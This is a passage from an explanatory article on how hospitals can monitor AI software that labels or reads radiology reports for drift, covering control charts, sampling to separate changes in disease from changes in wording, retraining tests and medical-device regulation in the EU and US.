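In an extreme case from the same study, MAIRA-2, a model not optimised for MRI, began its description of one spine scan by reporting well-expanded, clear lungs. Its average BERTScore on a set of spine reports was still 89.7, compared with 91.1 for ChatGPT-5.0.

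A hospital can check a score in the same way before relying on it. Staff can take a few dozen local reports and write two versions of each, one with harmless rewording and one with a reversed or misplaced finding. If the second version doesn't consistently score lower, the hospital should compare findings one by one instead.

### What to watch in daily use

Once the software is running, the hospital can track a few easily collected measures and investigate when they change, because labelling every report would defeat the software's purpose. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, suggests recording what the input looks like when a hospital accepts an AI tool, then watching for changes from that baseline. The statement is about image software, but the same approach works for text.

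To track new vocabulary, a program can calculate the share of reports containing a word or symbol absent from the baseline period, and list the new ones. New drug names and misspellings will appear every week, so sorting the list by frequency and author makes it more useful. A hospital can also track the average of the per-report scores for unfamiliar text described earlier. None of these measures detects a familiar symbol used with a new meaning.

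The hospital can monitor the software's output by tracking how often it marks each finding as present, absent, uncertain or blank, and should do this separately for each type of scan. At Northwestern Medicine, the software flagged 33.0% of chest CTs without contrast but only 1.1% of portable chest X-rays. The combined rate was 4.2%, and it would rise to 6.8% if the number of those CTs doubled and nothing else changed.

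Staff corrections are the most direct sign of errors, but many errors go uncorrected. Only 16.9% of ordering physicians at Northwestern Medicine acknowledged the findings that the system highlighted. Of the 4,978 recorded responses, 9.4% were "not applicable for patient", which could mean a false alarm or an unsuitable recommendation. Corrections also reveal false alarms much more readily than missed findings, because doctors can't correct an alert they never receive. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, a UK article, similarly says that adverse event reports are likely to be insufficient, and suggests that radiologists reread a random selection of the X-rays that the software called normal.

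### Control charts

Any of these measures will vary from week to week, so the hospital needs a rule for deciding when a change is worth investigating. Factories have long used *control charts* for this. The simplest raises an alarm when a value falls more than three standard deviations ($3\sigma$) from its usual average, $\mu$. A *CUSUM* chart adds up smaller deviations over time. For increases, its running total is

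$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + x_i - \mu - k)$$

where $x_i$ is the latest value and $k$ is an allowance for ordinary variation, often $\sigma/2$. The alarm sounds when the total exceeds a threshold, commonly $4\sigma$.

Suppose a department produces about 1,500 reports a week. In a typical week, 4.0% of them contain a word absent from the baseline, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. A new group of trainees raises the share to 4.6%. This is below the three-sigma limit of 5.5%, so that chart probably won't signal a change for a long time. The CUSUM total, after subtracting the allowance of 0.25, grows by 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35 each week and passes the threshold of 2.0 in the sixth week, when it reaches 2.1.

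*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues, 2024) compared the CUSUM and three-sigma charts on simulated streams of 100 images a day. In one test, the share of CT images in the wrong orientation rose from at most 1% to between 3% and 5% after a month. CUSUM raised an alarm two days after the change. The three-sigma chart raised one on day 37, about a week after the change, but its readings were back within the limits on the following days. An image in the wrong orientation is easier to recognise than a reworded comment, so a hospital shouldn't expect alarms this fast for text.

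Tracking more measures also produces more false alarms. With 14 findings charted weekly for a year, a three-sigma rule would give about two alarms by chance, assuming the values follow a normal distribution. A threshold low enough to catch every small change could cause so many false alarms that staff soon start ignoring the charts.

### Has the disease changed, or the wording?

A labeller's output can't show by itself why a rate has changed. As an invented example, a hospital writes 5,000 chest reports a month, of which 200 describe a pneumothorax. The labeller finds 90% of them, so it marks 180. The next month it marks only 144, and there are two possible explanations:

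- Only 160 patients had a pneumothorax, and the labeller still found 90% of them.
- There were 200 cases as before, but some doctors started using a new abbreviation, and recall fell to 72%.

*Validation is not enough*, a study of clinical AI after deployment, calls the first sort of change population drift and counts changes in documentation as workflow drift. It doesn't treat the two as mutually exclusive. A new template could easily arrive in the same month as a wave of influenza.

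Labelling a small sample of reports each month can separate the two explanations, because recall falls only under the second, but the sample has to contain enough pneumothorax cases. A random sample of 200 reports would include about six under the first explanation and eight under the second, which is too small a difference to tell them apart. The missed cases are all among the 4,856 reports that the labeller didn't mark, with 16 under the first explanation and 56 under the second.

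The hospital could find them with a broad search for anything that might suggest a pneumothorax, including unfamiliar abbreviations. If this search picked out 400 of the unmarked reports and caught all the missed cases, a random 100 of those 400 would contain about four cases under the first explanation and 14 under the second, a difference large enough to notice. The search could miss a phrase that nobody thought of, so the sample should still include some fully random reports.

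It also helps to run the software every month on the same set of old labelled reports. Their wording can't change, so any change in the answers beyond the usual random variation must come from the software or its settings.

| What happened | Rate of the finding | Same old reports | Newly labelled reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer patients have a pneumothorax | Falls | No change | Fewer cases, similar recall |
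| Doctors use a new abbreviation | Usually falls | No change | Similar number of cases, lower recall |
| The supplier replaces the model | Rises, falls or stays the same | Answers change | Recall may rise or fall |

*DEPLOYR* (2023), a framework for running models inside medical record systems, tracks inputs, correct labels and predictions together. When performance shifts, staff can check whether the data changed too.

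Software that misreads reports can also distort the monitoring of other software. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) describes using language models to extract the radiologist's conclusion from the final report, which is then treated as the correct answer when assessing an image-reading tool. If the text software misses a new abbreviation for a bleed, the image tool's correct alert will be counted as a false alarm. A person should read some of the reports on which the two disagree before anyone adjusts the image tool.

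### Drift in systems that read reports

*Machine Learning Model Drift* (2022) examined a program that finds recommendations for further imaging and was trained on 1,000 reports from 2016. On 485 reports from 2019 and 2020, it had a recall of 0.66 and a precision of 0.86. A different type of model, trained on both old and new reports, had a recall of 0.80 and a precision of 0.90. About 11% of the reports contained a recommendation, so the second model found roughly eight more of the 55.

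*Addressing 'model drift' to recover AI performance*, Murphy's article on the study, says that the original program's precision and recall had been declining, but neither the article nor the study's abstract gives its earlier scores. The new model might have done better even on the 2016 reports, so the 0.14 gap in recall doesn't measure drift. Retraining the original program with newer reports didn't help. Its recall fell to 0.54, though the drop wasn't significant. A hospital that retrains a model locally therefore has to repeat the whole test before using the new version.

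A hosted language model's behavior can also drift even if the reports stay the same. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, cites a study in which GPT-4 answered a set of radiology exam questions twice, several months apart, and changed 25.5% of its answers. Some of those changes may be due to ordinary randomness rather than drift.

There's no obvious interval for retesting. *Time Matters* (Liu, He and Huang, 2024) studied language models on three biomedical tasks and found that how much performance dropped over time depended on the task and the statistical method used to measure the drop. A sensible minimum would be a scheduled test a few times a year, plus one whenever the hospital changes its templates, dictation software or model, or hires a large group of new radiologists.

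### Which systems are medical devices?

The legal duty to monitor depends largely on what the software is for. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating patients. The manufacturer must then collect and review experience with the product throughout its life. A hospital that builds such software for its own use can avoid many of the regulation's requirements if it meets certain conditions, including reviewing clinical experience and correcting problems.

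In the US, whether software is regulated as a medical device also depends first on its intended use. Device manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can require further monitoring of particular products. However, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that advises clinicians from the definition of a device. To be excluded, the software must not analyse medical images, and clinicians must be able to independently review the basis for its advice.

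Both sets of rules would cover a vision-language model sold to diagnose disease from X-rays, but normally not a labeller that only sorts old reports for research. Software that pages a doctor about a reported bleed is harder to classify. It has a medical purpose and processes only text, so its status in the US may depend on whether the doctor has the time and information to check the report before acting.
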